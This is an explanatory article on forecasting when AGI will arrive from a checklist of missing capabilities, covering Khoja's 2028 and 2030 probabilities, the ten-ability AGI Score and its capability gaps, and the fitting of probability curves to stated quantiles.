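# Forecasting when AGI will arrive from a list of missing capabilities

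## What a forecast from missing capabilities consists of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that can do roughly the full range of cognitive work that people can. Researchers disagree about the exact definition, and much more about when such a system will exist. One way to forecast the date is to list the human abilities that AI systems still lack, judge how hard each would be to add, and turn those judgements into probabilities for different arrival dates.

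*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) includes a forecast of this kind by Khoja, who gives a 50% chance that a company will have publicly released a model with an AGI Score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines the AGI Score as a total from 0% to 100% across ten equally weighted cognitive abilities.

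Khoja's forecast has five parts, and any forecast from missing capabilities needs the same five:

- A checklist of abilities. Khoja's has ten entries, among them reasoning, working memory and visual processing.
- A score for current systems on that checklist. GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, got 57%.
- A threshold, meaning the score or condition that counts as arrival. Khoja sets it at 95%.
- A judgement about each capability gap, that is, each ability on the checklist that current systems lack or perform below the required level. Khoja and Hiscott ask whether ordinary research and engineering will close the gap, or whether it will take a breakthrough, or a shift as large as the Transformer (the neural-network design behind today's language models).
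- A rule that combines the judgements into dates. Khoja and Hiscott don't state one. They discuss the gaps, and then the two percentages appear.

The missing rule can make a large difference to the forecast. Khoja and Hiscott discuss seven areas in which GPT-4 and GPT-5 lose points. Suppose a forecaster thinks each of these seven gaps has a 90% chance of closing by the end of 2028. If the gaps close independently, the chance that all seven close by then is 0.9^7, or about 48%. If the same advances tend to close all of them, the chance could be almost 90%. Two people who agree about every gap can therefore differ by about 40 percentage points on the chance that all seven close in time.

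### Probabilities attached to dates

Khoja's 50% is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a person believes an event will happen. It is not a frequency, since nobody can run the next few years a hundred times and count. A commuter who sincerely puts 0.9 on catching the 8:15 train is using a subjective probability, and she should be willing to bet at about those odds. These numbers can be quite imprecise. In *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd very roughly puts 40% on AI with transformative effects within a few years, 30% on a slower path that gets there before 2036, and 30% on everything else. He adds that the figures can easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

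To forecast an event that could happen at any time, a forecaster needs an arrival distribution rather than a single probability. This function gives, for every date, the probability that the event has happened by then. For example, someone waiting for a parcel might put 10% on having it by Monday evening, 50% by Wednesday, 80% by Friday and 90% by the following Tuesday. The probability never falls as the days pass, and it need not reach 100%, because the parcel might get lost. If $T$ is the arrival date, the distribution is $F(t) = P(T \le t)$.

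A quantile is the date by which a stated share of the probability has accumulated, found by reading the same curve in the other direction, so the 80% quantile for the parcel is Friday. The 50% quantile, called the median, is Wednesday, which means the recipient thinks the parcel is as likely as not to arrive by Wednesday evening. An 80% interval runs from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile, here from Monday to the following Tuesday, and leaves a tenth of the probability on either side.

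In these terms, Khoja has given two points on a curve, a median at the end of 2028 and an 80% quantile at the end of 2030. He therefore puts 30% on arrival during 2029 or 2030, and 20% on later or never. The 80% quantile is different from the upper end of an 80% interval, which is the 90% quantile. He gives neither that nor the 10% quantile at the lower end. Two points also don't determine how the hazard rate (the chance of arrival per unit of time, given that it hasn't happened yet) changes from year to year. Todd expects the annual chance to drop substantially if AI that can contribute to AI research hasn't come by 2028–2032, because the growth in computing power and research staff will probably slow.

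Calibration is the standard for judging such numbers once the outcomes are known. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of every 100 days for which she announced a 70% chance of rain. A single dry day after a 70% forecast doesn't mean she made a mistake. AGI will arrive at most once, so a forecast of its arrival is hard to judge this way.

### What "AGI by 2028" leaves out

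Khoja's median of 2028 means he thinks the threshold is as likely as not to be reached by the end of that year. People often shorten a forecast like this to "AGI by 2028", which misstates the median and leaves out the event, the threshold and the conditions.

Khoja forecasts a public release. A company could have a model above 95% internally for months before releasing it, or never release it, and the forecast would count as unfulfilled all that time. Other forecasters date events that outsiders might not see. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) date the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which an AI company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep a team of the world's best humans without AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi lists other events that people mean by "timelines", such as the first impact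 in the physical world or the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Some of these events could be years apart.

The choice of threshold for AGI can move the forecast date by decades. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, AGI came in 2026, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra meets a definition the consultancy had published 13 months earlier, which requires effective work within a specific domain and under close supervision. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes an experiment in which people talked for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, and picked the AI as the human 73% of the time. Many had for decades treated passing this kind of test as a strong sign of AGI, but there was even less agreement about what this result meant. LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters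 surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a much higher threshold. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that LEAP's definition requires AI to outdo the top tenth of experts across non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost, and that the panel's median forecast is 2050. Lee criticizes the State of AI Report 2026, an investor's annual review that predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Under Forrester's definition, AGI had already arrived when that prediction was published, while under LEAP's the prediction is probably more than two decades early.

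A small change to the threshold on a single checklist can also change which models count as AGI. With ten abilities worth 10% each, a model with no long-term memory could still score 90%, so it would qualify at a threshold of 90% but not at 95%. Hendrycks and colleagues use this case as a warning and compare such a model to a person with amnesia. Other frameworks have no single threshold. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) discusses the ten-ability definition alongside "Levels of AGI", which rates how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it covers.

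Conditions are the part that forecasters most often leave unsaid. Todd's 40% holds "absent a major pause", and he names an economic crisis, a conflict over Taiwan and a regulatory crackdown as things that could push the larger training runs back by several years. Lifland and colleagues assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Khoja and Hiscott attach no condition, so a reader can't tell whether the 50% already allows for a war or a pause. The difference follows from a standard identity. If $A$ is arrival by the date and $C$ is the condition, then

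$$P(A) = P(A \mid C)\,P(C) + P(A \mid \text{not } C)\,P(\text{not } C).$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster puts the chance of AGI by a given date at 50% if nothing interrupts progress and 20% if something does, and thinks an interruption is 30% likely. Her overall probability is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 41%. Interruptions are plausible. In February 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of an invasion of Taiwan before 2030 at 25%, a figure that 80,000 Hours cites. *AI #197*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has published a second essay on pacing the development of frontier AI, this time with proposals for legislation.

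### Extending a trend, or just asking

Forecasters who don't work from a checklist mostly either extend a measured trend or ask people for a date. The best-known trend comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The trend is in the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model completes at a given success rate. 80,000 Hours puts the horizon at three hours for 80% success in September 2026, doubling every four months. A working month is about 167 hours, or 5.8 more doublings, so the trend would reach month-long tasks in just under two years, in 2028. This method doesn't require naming any missing ability, but it assumes that whatever produced the past doublings will also get models past the obstacles ahead. A gap forecast names the obstacles and assumes that the list is complete. Asking people for a date requires neither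 a list nor a trend. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in two to three years, and LEAP's 2050 date also comes from a direct question. Such an answer can draw on everything the person knows, but others can't see which obstacle it depends on, so they can't correct it piece by piece.

### Which steps rest on measurement

The main measurement in a gap forecast is the score for current systems, and even that depends heavily on human judgment. The ten abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists based on more than a century of statistical analysis of human test results. That analysis is good evidence about how abilities group together in humans, but applying the list to AI is a choice. So is weighting the abilities equally, which Hendrycks and colleagues call one of many possible configurations. They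 specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and people grade the models by hand, so two careful graders can reach different totals. The score also becomes outdated. In August 2026 their project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% described a model that was already a year old.

The remaining steps rely on judgement. The threshold is a convention. Khoja and Hiscott cite test results when they discuss the gaps, but a rising score on a spatial-reasoning test doesn't show that ordinary engineering will close the gap. They use their own judgement to decide whether it will, and again to turn seven verdicts into two dates.

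Trend forecasts are somewhat more objective than this, but someone still has to decide how far the trend must go. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than give up AI for software work. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the time horizon that he thinks this requires from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. At a doubling time of four months, that cut alone makes the forecast about six months earlier. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, for reasons that also included newer data and a faster estimated doubling time. By August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

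The measured part is also open to dispute. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI to argue that models can only manage much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks, and that the gap is growing. If he's right, the line is accurate for benchmarks but overstates the length of tasks that models can manage in real research.

A single number can also combine measurement and guesswork. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It also guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues derived a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI. Largely because of METR's report, they all now think the Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027. Their separate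 extrapolations give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, so the choice of curve changes the date by more than a year even when the threshold is fixed.

### Evidence about the method

Several kinds of evidence bear on how far to trust dates like these, and they test different parts of the forecast. Published checklist forecasts show how forecasters use the gaps and where they leave out a step, but reading them can't establish whether the dates are right. Mathematics can settle which dates follow from a given set of judgements, so anyone can find the error when a forecaster's dates don't follow, but dates that do follow may still rest on bad judgements. Simulation models help identify which assumption the date is most sensitive to. Chains of conditional probabilities, in which a forecaster multiplies the chances of all the required steps, show how much the result depends on how the forecaster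 divides the problem into steps.

Researchers can test the judgements themselves with surveys and experiments. If rewording the question leads the same experts to give very different dates, a single expert's 50% estimate deserves less weight, however careful the checklist was.

Researchers can test calibration only against a track record, and forecasts of AGI's arrival can't provide one, so they have to use long-range forecasts of other technologies and shorter forecasts of AI progress that have already come due. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts of the second kind against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. These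 results are useful evidence about the direction of the errors, but weaker evidence about calibration than the number of forecasts suggests, because all the forecasts cover the same 18 months and one unexpected surge in progress would make nearly everyone look too slow.

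## A scored checklist and the dates drawn from it

Khoja's two dates refer to an AGI Score above 95%, so their meaning depends on what a model has to do to score that high. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its cognitive skills. Their checklist comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which arranges human cognition in three layers: a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities below those.

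The list of ten is an adaptation of the theory. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the list to 16 broad abilities listed by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who is also a co-author of the AGI definition. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities and defined their ten from the rest. They split long-term memory, which the older list treats as a single ability, into storage (learning and keeping new things) and retrieval (recalling what is already there). This split greatly affects how far from AGI current models look.

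Each ability is worth 10 points, divided among narrower tasks worth one to four points each. Mathematics, for example, has five areas, and a model gets one point per area for rudimentary skill and a second for proficiency. Speed has ten one-point tasks, such as reading, reacting to a stimulus and moving a mouse pointer, and a model gets the point if it's at least as fast as an average well-educated adult. Many tasks have a pass mark on an existing benchmark, and a model just below the mark usually gets no credit.

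The full results are below. The last column is simply 10 minus GPT-5's score.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Points GPT-5 lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 6 |
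| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **43** |

GPT-5 gained 30 points over GPT-4, but none in memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. Those three abilities account for 23 of the 43 points it still lacks.

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten domains equally because they say they are agnostic about which abilities matter most. In humans, on-the-spot reasoning predicts performance on many other tests, which could justify giving it more weight, but they point out that this correlation may not hold for AI systems. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of judging claims about AGI, credits the checklist with fixing its domains in advance, so a company can't declare success by counting only the domains where its model does well.

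### What a score above 95% requires

The threshold is a score above 95%. Scores go up in whole points, so a model needs at least 96 and can lose at most four points across the checklist. A zero in any one ability caps the score at 90, and even a model with perfect scores elsewhere needs at least six out of ten in its weakest ability.

This is close to requiring every ability, with one odd exception. Avoiding hallucinations (confident false statements) is worth four points, so a model that hallucinates as often as GPT-5 but is perfect at everything else would score 96 and count as AGI. A model whose only flaw was failing half of the memory-storage tasks would score 95 and just miss.

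The strictness also means that any one of several gaps that seem minor can alone keep the forecast from coming true. GPT-5 is missing seven points in speed, more than in vision or hallucinations, and a model with the same speed score could score at most 93 overall.

### Average or weakest link

A common objection to the AGI Score is that it lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that abilities depend on each other, as reasoning depends on working memory, and that a system with a near-total failure in one of them isn't general whatever its average. He replaces the average with a family of averages that penalise imbalance to different degrees. If $s_i$ is the score on ability $i$ as a fraction of 1, the generalised mean is

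$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, low scores count for more: $p = 0$ gives the geometric mean (as a limit), $p = -1$ the harmonic mean, and very negative values approach the lowest score. For a model with just two abilities, at 90% and 10%, the ordinary average is 50%, the geometric mean 30% and the harmonic mean 18%. Fourati doesn't pick one value of $p$. He averages $M_p$ over all values from −1 to 1, and by this measure GPT-5 gets 24% and GPT-4 gets 7%. (He gives GPT-5's plain average as 58%, one point more than the published total.)

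The objection is reasonable, and Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede it, since they recommend reporting the full profile alongside the total. But the 24% depends heavily on choices of method. Any zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth, a constant that nothing about GPT-5 determines. With a floor of one hundredth instead, GPT-5 would score about 36%. The result is even more sensitive to the decision to split long-term memory in two. If storage and retrieval were a single ability, as in McGrew's older list, GPT-5 would score 20% on it, have no zeros, and get about 54% on Fourati's measure. The plain average would move only from 57% to 61%.

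Fourati also simulates a successor to GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 30% instead of 0% on memory storage, and finds that its overall score rises substantially. The calculation gives about 54%, up from 24%, while the plain average rises by three points. A measure that more than doubles when one ability improves from nothing to poor would be very hard to extrapolate to a date. As evidence for his measure, Fourati notes that GPT-5's 24% is closer than its plain average to the roughly 18% and 10% that two versions of the model scored on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult set of reasoning puzzles. This seems like weak evidence, because percentages on different tests have no common unit and could agree by accident.

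The plain average is easy to compute, responds to gradual progress and needs no floor constant. More importantly for Khoja's forecast, the choice of average hardly matters near the threshold. For a model with full marks on nine abilities and 60% on the tenth, the ordinary average is 96%, the geometric mean 95% and the harmonic mean 94%. Fourati's critique therefore affects how far GPT-5 appears to be from AGI much more than it affects which models would count as AGI.

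### The gaps one by one

Khoja and Hiscott judge how hard the remaining gaps are by sorting the advances that might close them into three classes. "Business as usual" is incremental research and engineering. A "standard breakthrough" is an advance on the scale of OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering. A "paradigm shift" is an advance on the scale of the pretrained Transformer. They expect business as usual to close every gap except memory storage, which they think needs a standard breakthrough. They think no gap is likely to need a paradigm shift.

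Their evidence includes results on four benchmarks. The table sets these against the pass marks that Hendrycks and colleagues require.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o (2024) | GPT-5 (2025) | Pass mark | Points at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPACE (spatial reasoning; results on a subset) | 43.8% | 70.8% | above 80% | 2 |
| IntPhys 2 (is this video physically plausible?) | – | best models slightly above chance | above 85% | 2 |
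| MindCube (spatial memory) | 38.8% | 59.7% | above 90%, on a smaller version | 1 |
| SimpleQA (rate of false answers) | – | over 30% | under 5% | 4 |

The four benchmarks are relevant to only 9 of the 43 points GPT-5 lacks, and a model must also pass other tests to earn some of those 9. For the other 34, the class rests on a more general argument.

The case for business as usual is fairly good for visual reasoning. Scores on SPACE rose 27 points in the 15 months from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and at that pace models would reach the pass mark in about five more months. People average 88.9%, so the pass mark is somewhat below human level. The case is much weaker for intuitive physics, because there was no upward trend to extend. Some researchers, such as Yann LeCun, have also argued that understanding the physical world may require more fundamental advances. Khoja and Hiscott reply that general progress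 tends to lift results on many tests at once. They say a large improvement on IntPhys 2 from ordinary engineering "would not surprise" them, which is a much weaker claim than saying they expect one.

Later evidence on vision is mixed. In late 2025, the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit where Hendrycks and Khoja work, launched a dashboard that ranks models on tests including navigation, mental visualization and intuitive physics. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the vision ranking and improved by double digits on models only weeks older on some of the dashboard's tests, which is what business as usual would look like. But *SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) still describes spatial reasoning as a major challenge for models that handle both images and text. Epoch AI's *SpatialViz-Bench* page, which covers a test of mental rotation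 and folding that the AGI definition also uses, puts people at about 82% and models far lower. However, its model results come from the benchmark's original paper, so they can't show whether 2026 models have caught up.

GPT-5's shortfall in on-the-spot reasoning is smaller, and Khoja and Hiscott argue that most of it comes from poor visual perception. Models do worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual IQ test about finding the rule behind a pattern. When they get the same puzzles as text, the best models score 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. An engineer also found that models did much worse on ARC-AGI, a test of finding rules from a few examples, when the puzzles were enlarged but their logic stayed the same. Both comparisons are quite convincing because they change only how the puzzle is presented. But they don't explain the whole gap, since GPT-5 also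 scored zero on adaptation, which means working out an unstated rule from feedback and dropping it when the rule changes.

The evidence of progress is clearest for adaptation. Hendrycks and colleagues link it to ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that a player must figure out without instructions. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* uses the logs of two 2026 models to examine how they failed at these games. The best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026, according to ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up, as ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and 99.9% on a set-up with context-management features that OpenAI designed. The difference between the two scores comes from software around the same model, which fits business as usual. But adaptation is worth one point, and its formal test is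 a card-sorting task rather than ARC-AGI-3.

On hearing, Khoja and Hiscott argue that the leading AI companies were behind only because they hadn't put much effort into it. Sesame AI, a start-up that makes voice companions, had far better voice models, so the techniques evidently exist. This working example supports business as usual better than most benchmark trends do.

They make a similar argument for speed, where costs and response times at a given level of performance have fallen greatly every year. But in the AGI Score, a model's thinking time counts toward the time limit, and GPT-5 sometimes reasons at length about simple tasks. The advance that raised the reasoning score can therefore hold down the speed score, and GPT-5 got the same three points for speed as GPT-4. Ordinary engineering could plausibly fix this, but a general fall in the cost of computing doesn't show that companies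 will fix it.

Working memory for text is already at human level or better, and Khoja and Hiscott expect sight and sound to follow. On MindCube, where a model must build a mental map of a place from a few images, scores would reach 90% around mid-2027 if they kept rising at the rate they did from GPT-4o to GPT-5. In July 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, listed people at about 95% on part of the test and frontier models far lower. The gap therefore remained, at least among models on the public leaderboard, but this is consistent with the 2025 trend and is only weak evidence against the classification.

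The argument about hallucinations is again that another company has nearly solved the problem, since Anthropic's Claude models hallucinated far less often than GPT-5 on SimpleQA. The test asks very specific factual questions without internet access, and the pass mark limits only false answers, so a company could make progress by training its model to decline more questions, even if the model knew no more than before. Even so, *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* reports that GPT-5.5, a predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, set records on important benchmarks but still had difficulty telling what it knew from what it didn't. That suggests OpenAI hadn't closed this gap as a side effect of general progress, though it doesn't show how far the model was from 5%.

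### Memory storage and the missing breakthrough

The largest gap is in memory storage, which Khoja and Hiscott also call the most uncertain. Companies normally stop changing a model's weights once training ends, so the model learns nothing lasting from the people who use it. The memory-storage tests check whether a model can retain new information. In one, the model reads a new 3,000-word story and must answer questions about the plot after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. In another, it must still follow a user's style preferences a week later without a reminder. The second part of each test takes place in a new session, with external tools switched off.

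The new session is meant to rule out what Hendrycks and colleagues call a "capability contortion", in which one strength hides a missing ability. A model with a long context window (the text it can take in at once) can appear to remember by rereading everything. They argue that this takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They suggest a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience.

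Khoja and Hiscott expect a standard breakthrough, and nothing larger, because the leading companies are working on the problem and their leaders think existing ideas are close. They quote Amodei describing a model that updates its weights while it reads. Company leaders know about unpublished research, so their opinions are some evidence, but they have an interest in sounding optimistic, and none of this is a measurement. *Position* (2026), a paper on human memory and AGI, is less encouraging. It argues that planning, symbolic reasoning and awareness of one's own thinking rely on explicit memory, the kind the brain's hippocampus supports, and can't arise from statistical learning alone. If so, more training of the usual kind won't be enough. This doesn't imply a paradigm shift, because the paper proposes adding explicit memory to language models rather than replacing them.

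A different checklist could make the same gap much easier to close. Google DeepMind's framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), treats learning and memory as separate abilities. Failing to take in a new fact is a failure of learning, and losing it later is a failure of memory. The framework takes no position on how a system implements memory and recommends testing only how well the system keeps track of information over time. An assistant that saves notes about each user and searches them in later sessions could therefore do well on DeepMind's memory tests if the note system works well. Under the rules of Hendrycks and colleagues, a grader would have to decide whether the notes are an external tool, and if they are, the assistant might get no points. Up to ten points depend on that decision, and a system can lose only four and still reach the threshold. The decision also affects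 how the gap is classed, since building a good note-taking system sounds more like business as usual than a breakthrough.

It's hard to say how much of the memory gap remains in late 2026 without AGI Scores for newer models. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, still used the scores from the original table. Better memory features in products wouldn't settle the matter without new grading. Even a passing grade wouldn't show whether a breakthrough or a long series of small improvements produced it, so the classification would still be hard to check.

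### From three classes to two dates

Khoja's forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030 can't be derived from the classes alone, because they describe the size of an advance but not how long it takes. Khoja and Hiscott give one past example of a standard breakthrough and one of a paradigm shift, which isn't enough to estimate how often either happens, and they don't say how long the business-as-usual gaps should take to close.

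Because of this, a reader who disagrees with the dates can't tell which number to dispute. If Khoja thinks there's an 80% chance that all the business-as-usual gaps close by the end of 2028, his 50% implies about a 63% chance of the memory breakthrough by then (0.5/0.8, treating the two as independent). If he thinks those gaps are practically certain to close, it implies only about a 50% chance of the breakthrough. New evidence about intuitive physics would matter a good deal in the first case but hardly at all in the second.

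Khoja later added a note to the Substack version of his article with Hiscott, saying that the latest batch of models makes him "more confident in the forecast" and repeating the same dates and percentages. So he presumably doesn't mean that AGI has become more likely by 2028. He may mean that he now expects further evidence to change his mind less. He doesn't say which models or which gaps he has in mind, so it's difficult to learn much from the note. He also puts the threshold at 95% or more instead of above 95%, so the model that manages only half of the memory tasks would meet it.

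It might be possible to forecast a date from the rise in scores alone, without examining the gaps. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so the score rose 30 points in about 2.4 years, or 12.5 points a year. GPT-5 is 38 points short of 95. At that rate, scores would reach 95 in about three years, in late summer 2028, only a few months before Khoja's median.

The agreement shouldn't reassure anyone much. A straight line fits any two points, so the fit provides no evidence that progress is linear and no estimate of the error. The projected date is also sensitive to small changes in the grading. The line would reach 95 in spring 2029 if a different grader had given GPT-5 54 points, and in early 2028 if the grader had given it 60. Ten of the 30 points gained came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero, and a company can add each new kind of input only once.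 Without those ten points, the rate is about 8 points a year, and the line reaches 95 in early 2030.

A bigger problem is that the line holds only if progress starts in abilities where there has been none. If future models became perfect in the other seven abilities but made no progress in memory storage, memory retrieval or speed, the score would stop at 77. The score could also jump because of all-or-nothing pass marks, since a model whose hallucination rate fell below 5% would gain four points at once. To judge whether a plateau or a jump is more likely, a forecaster has to look at the individual gaps. Hendrycks and colleagues were more cautious about dates than Khoja. In October 2025 they listed the main barriers and said only that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year.

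In the same month, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away. Khoja's median at the time was a little over three years away, about a third as long. Karpathy pointed to much the same gaps as Khoja and Hiscott, including a lack of continual learning and weak handling of images and other media.

Part of the difference may come from what each side means by AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, argues that much of the apparent disagreement about timelines comes from differing definitions, and Khoja and Hiscott don't claim that Karpathy uses theirs. The AGI Score leaves out specialised job skills, and its designers say it doesn't directly predict automation. If Karpathy means an AI that could replace a typical employee, then a model could score 96% in 2028 and his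 AGI could still arrive in 2035. But the two sides may also disagree about how long it will take to invent a working long-term memory. One way to find out would be to ask both sides for the probability that a model passes the memory-storage tests by the end of 2028, since that question doesn't depend on how they define AGI.

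## The mathematics of turning probabilities into a distribution over dates

Khoja's forecast gives a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Getting anything else from it, such as the 10% quantile or the chance of arrival in 2027, requires drawing a curve through those two points. The usual method is to choose a family of curves with a known formula and find the member that passes through both. Khoja published the forecast on 22 October 2025, so the two dates are 3.19 and 5.19 years after publication.

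### Fitting a curve to two dates

A common choice is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows the familiar bell curve. It never gives a negative waiting time, and it has a long tail toward late dates. Its quantiles are

$$t_p = e^{\mu + \sigma z_p},$$

where $z_p$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the probability below it, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the two numbers to find. For the median, $z_{0.5} = 0$, so $e^{\mu} = 3.19$. For the 80% quantile, $z_{0.8} = 0.842$, so

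$$\sigma = \frac{\ln(5.19/3.19)}{0.842} \approx 0.58.$$

The 10% quantile, with $z_{0.1} = -1.282$, is 1.52 years after the forecast, around the start of May 2027. The 90% quantile, with $z_{0.9} = 1.282$, is 6.69 years after the forecast, in early July 2032.

Engineers often use the Weibull distribution instead, for example to model how long machine parts last. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards agency, applies it to automotive fuel pumps and finds that about 30% fail within five years. The formula is

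$$F(t) = 1 - e^{-(t/s)^k},$$

with a scale $s$ and a shape $k$. Khoja's median requires $(3.19/s)^k = \ln 2$ and his 80% quantile requires $(5.19/s)^k = \ln 5$. Dividing one equation by the other removes $s$:

$$k = \frac{\ln(\ln 5/\ln 2)}{\ln(5.19/3.19)} \approx 1.73.$$

The scale is then about 3.94 years. This curve's 10% quantile is in November 2026, almost six months earlier than the lognormal's, and its 90% quantile is in March 2032.

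One answer to the LessWrong question *What's a good probability distribution family to use for AGI timelines?* calls the lognormal a good first guess but says both its tails are too small. Its suggested alternatives include the log-logistic, which has a similar shape but heavier tails. All three curves below pass through Khoja's two points.

| Curve | 10% quantile | 90% quantile | 99% quantile | Chance by end of 2026 | Chance of arrival after 2040 |
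|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | May 2027 | July 2032 | January 2038 | 4% | 0.3% |
| Weibull | November 2026 | March 2032 | May 2035 | 12% | 0.003% |
| Log-logistic | April 2027 | September 2032 | October 2041 | 6% | 1.2% |

The curves are within about six months of each other at the 90% quantile, which is a small difference for a forecast this uncertain. They differ much more in the tails, where the chance of arrival by the end of 2026 varies by a factor of almost three and the chance of arrival after 2040 by a factor of several hundred. Khoja's two answers give no reason to prefer one curve over another, so a tail probability from such a fit depends mostly on which curve was chosen.

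This problem also arises outside AI. *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* (2008) shows a normal curve and two heavier-tailed ones that all fit the same expert's judgements. It warns that the tails could matter a lot when there are no data to correct them, and there are none on AGI's arrival.

### What a third answer adds

Asking for a third quantile can show that a family of curves is wrong, because a curve with two adjustable numbers generally can't pass through three points. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, gives Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Counting from early 2026, Kokotajlo put 10% on arrival within one year, 50% within four years, and 10% on more than 25 years. A lognormal is symmetric on a ratio scale, so if its 10% quantile is a quarter of the median, its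 90% quantile has to be four times the median, or 16 years. A lognormal fitted to Kokotajlo's first two answers would therefore put his 90% quantile nine years too early.

When the curve can't pass through every point, analysts have to decide which errors to accept. The standard practice, described in *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026), is to minimise the squared differences between the stated and fitted probabilities. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found that this can badly distort a forecast. He examined a large survey in which AI researchers each gave three pairs of dates and probabilities. Earlier analysts had fitted gamma distributions, another family with two adjustable numbers, to these answers. When the gamma fitted poorly, it often matched two of the points but was far from the third, which was always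 the 10% or 90% point. For example, one respondent thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve made it 99.98% likely.

Squared differences allow this because they count a five-point miss at 99% the same as a five-point miss at 50%, although the miss at 99% is a much bigger change in the odds. Adamczewski recommends the log loss instead. For stated probabilities $p_i$ and fitted probabilities $\hat{p}_i$, it is

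$$L = -\sum_i \left[p_i \ln \hat{p}_i + (1-p_i)\ln(1-\hat{p}_i)\right],$$

which grows very large when the curve is nearly certain of something the respondent doubts. He also used more flexible curves that pass through all three points. Neither change made much difference to the average across all respondents. This is reassuring for surveys, but it doesn't help with a single forecaster like Khoja, whose errors have nothing to average out against.

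Flexible curves also fail to fit some forecasts. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) tried four families of curves in turn on each survey respondent's forecast and accepted a fit only if it came close to every answer. The metalog, which was the most flexible family and the first it tried, worked for 66% of respondents. No family worked for 9%, so part of the analysis excluded their answers.

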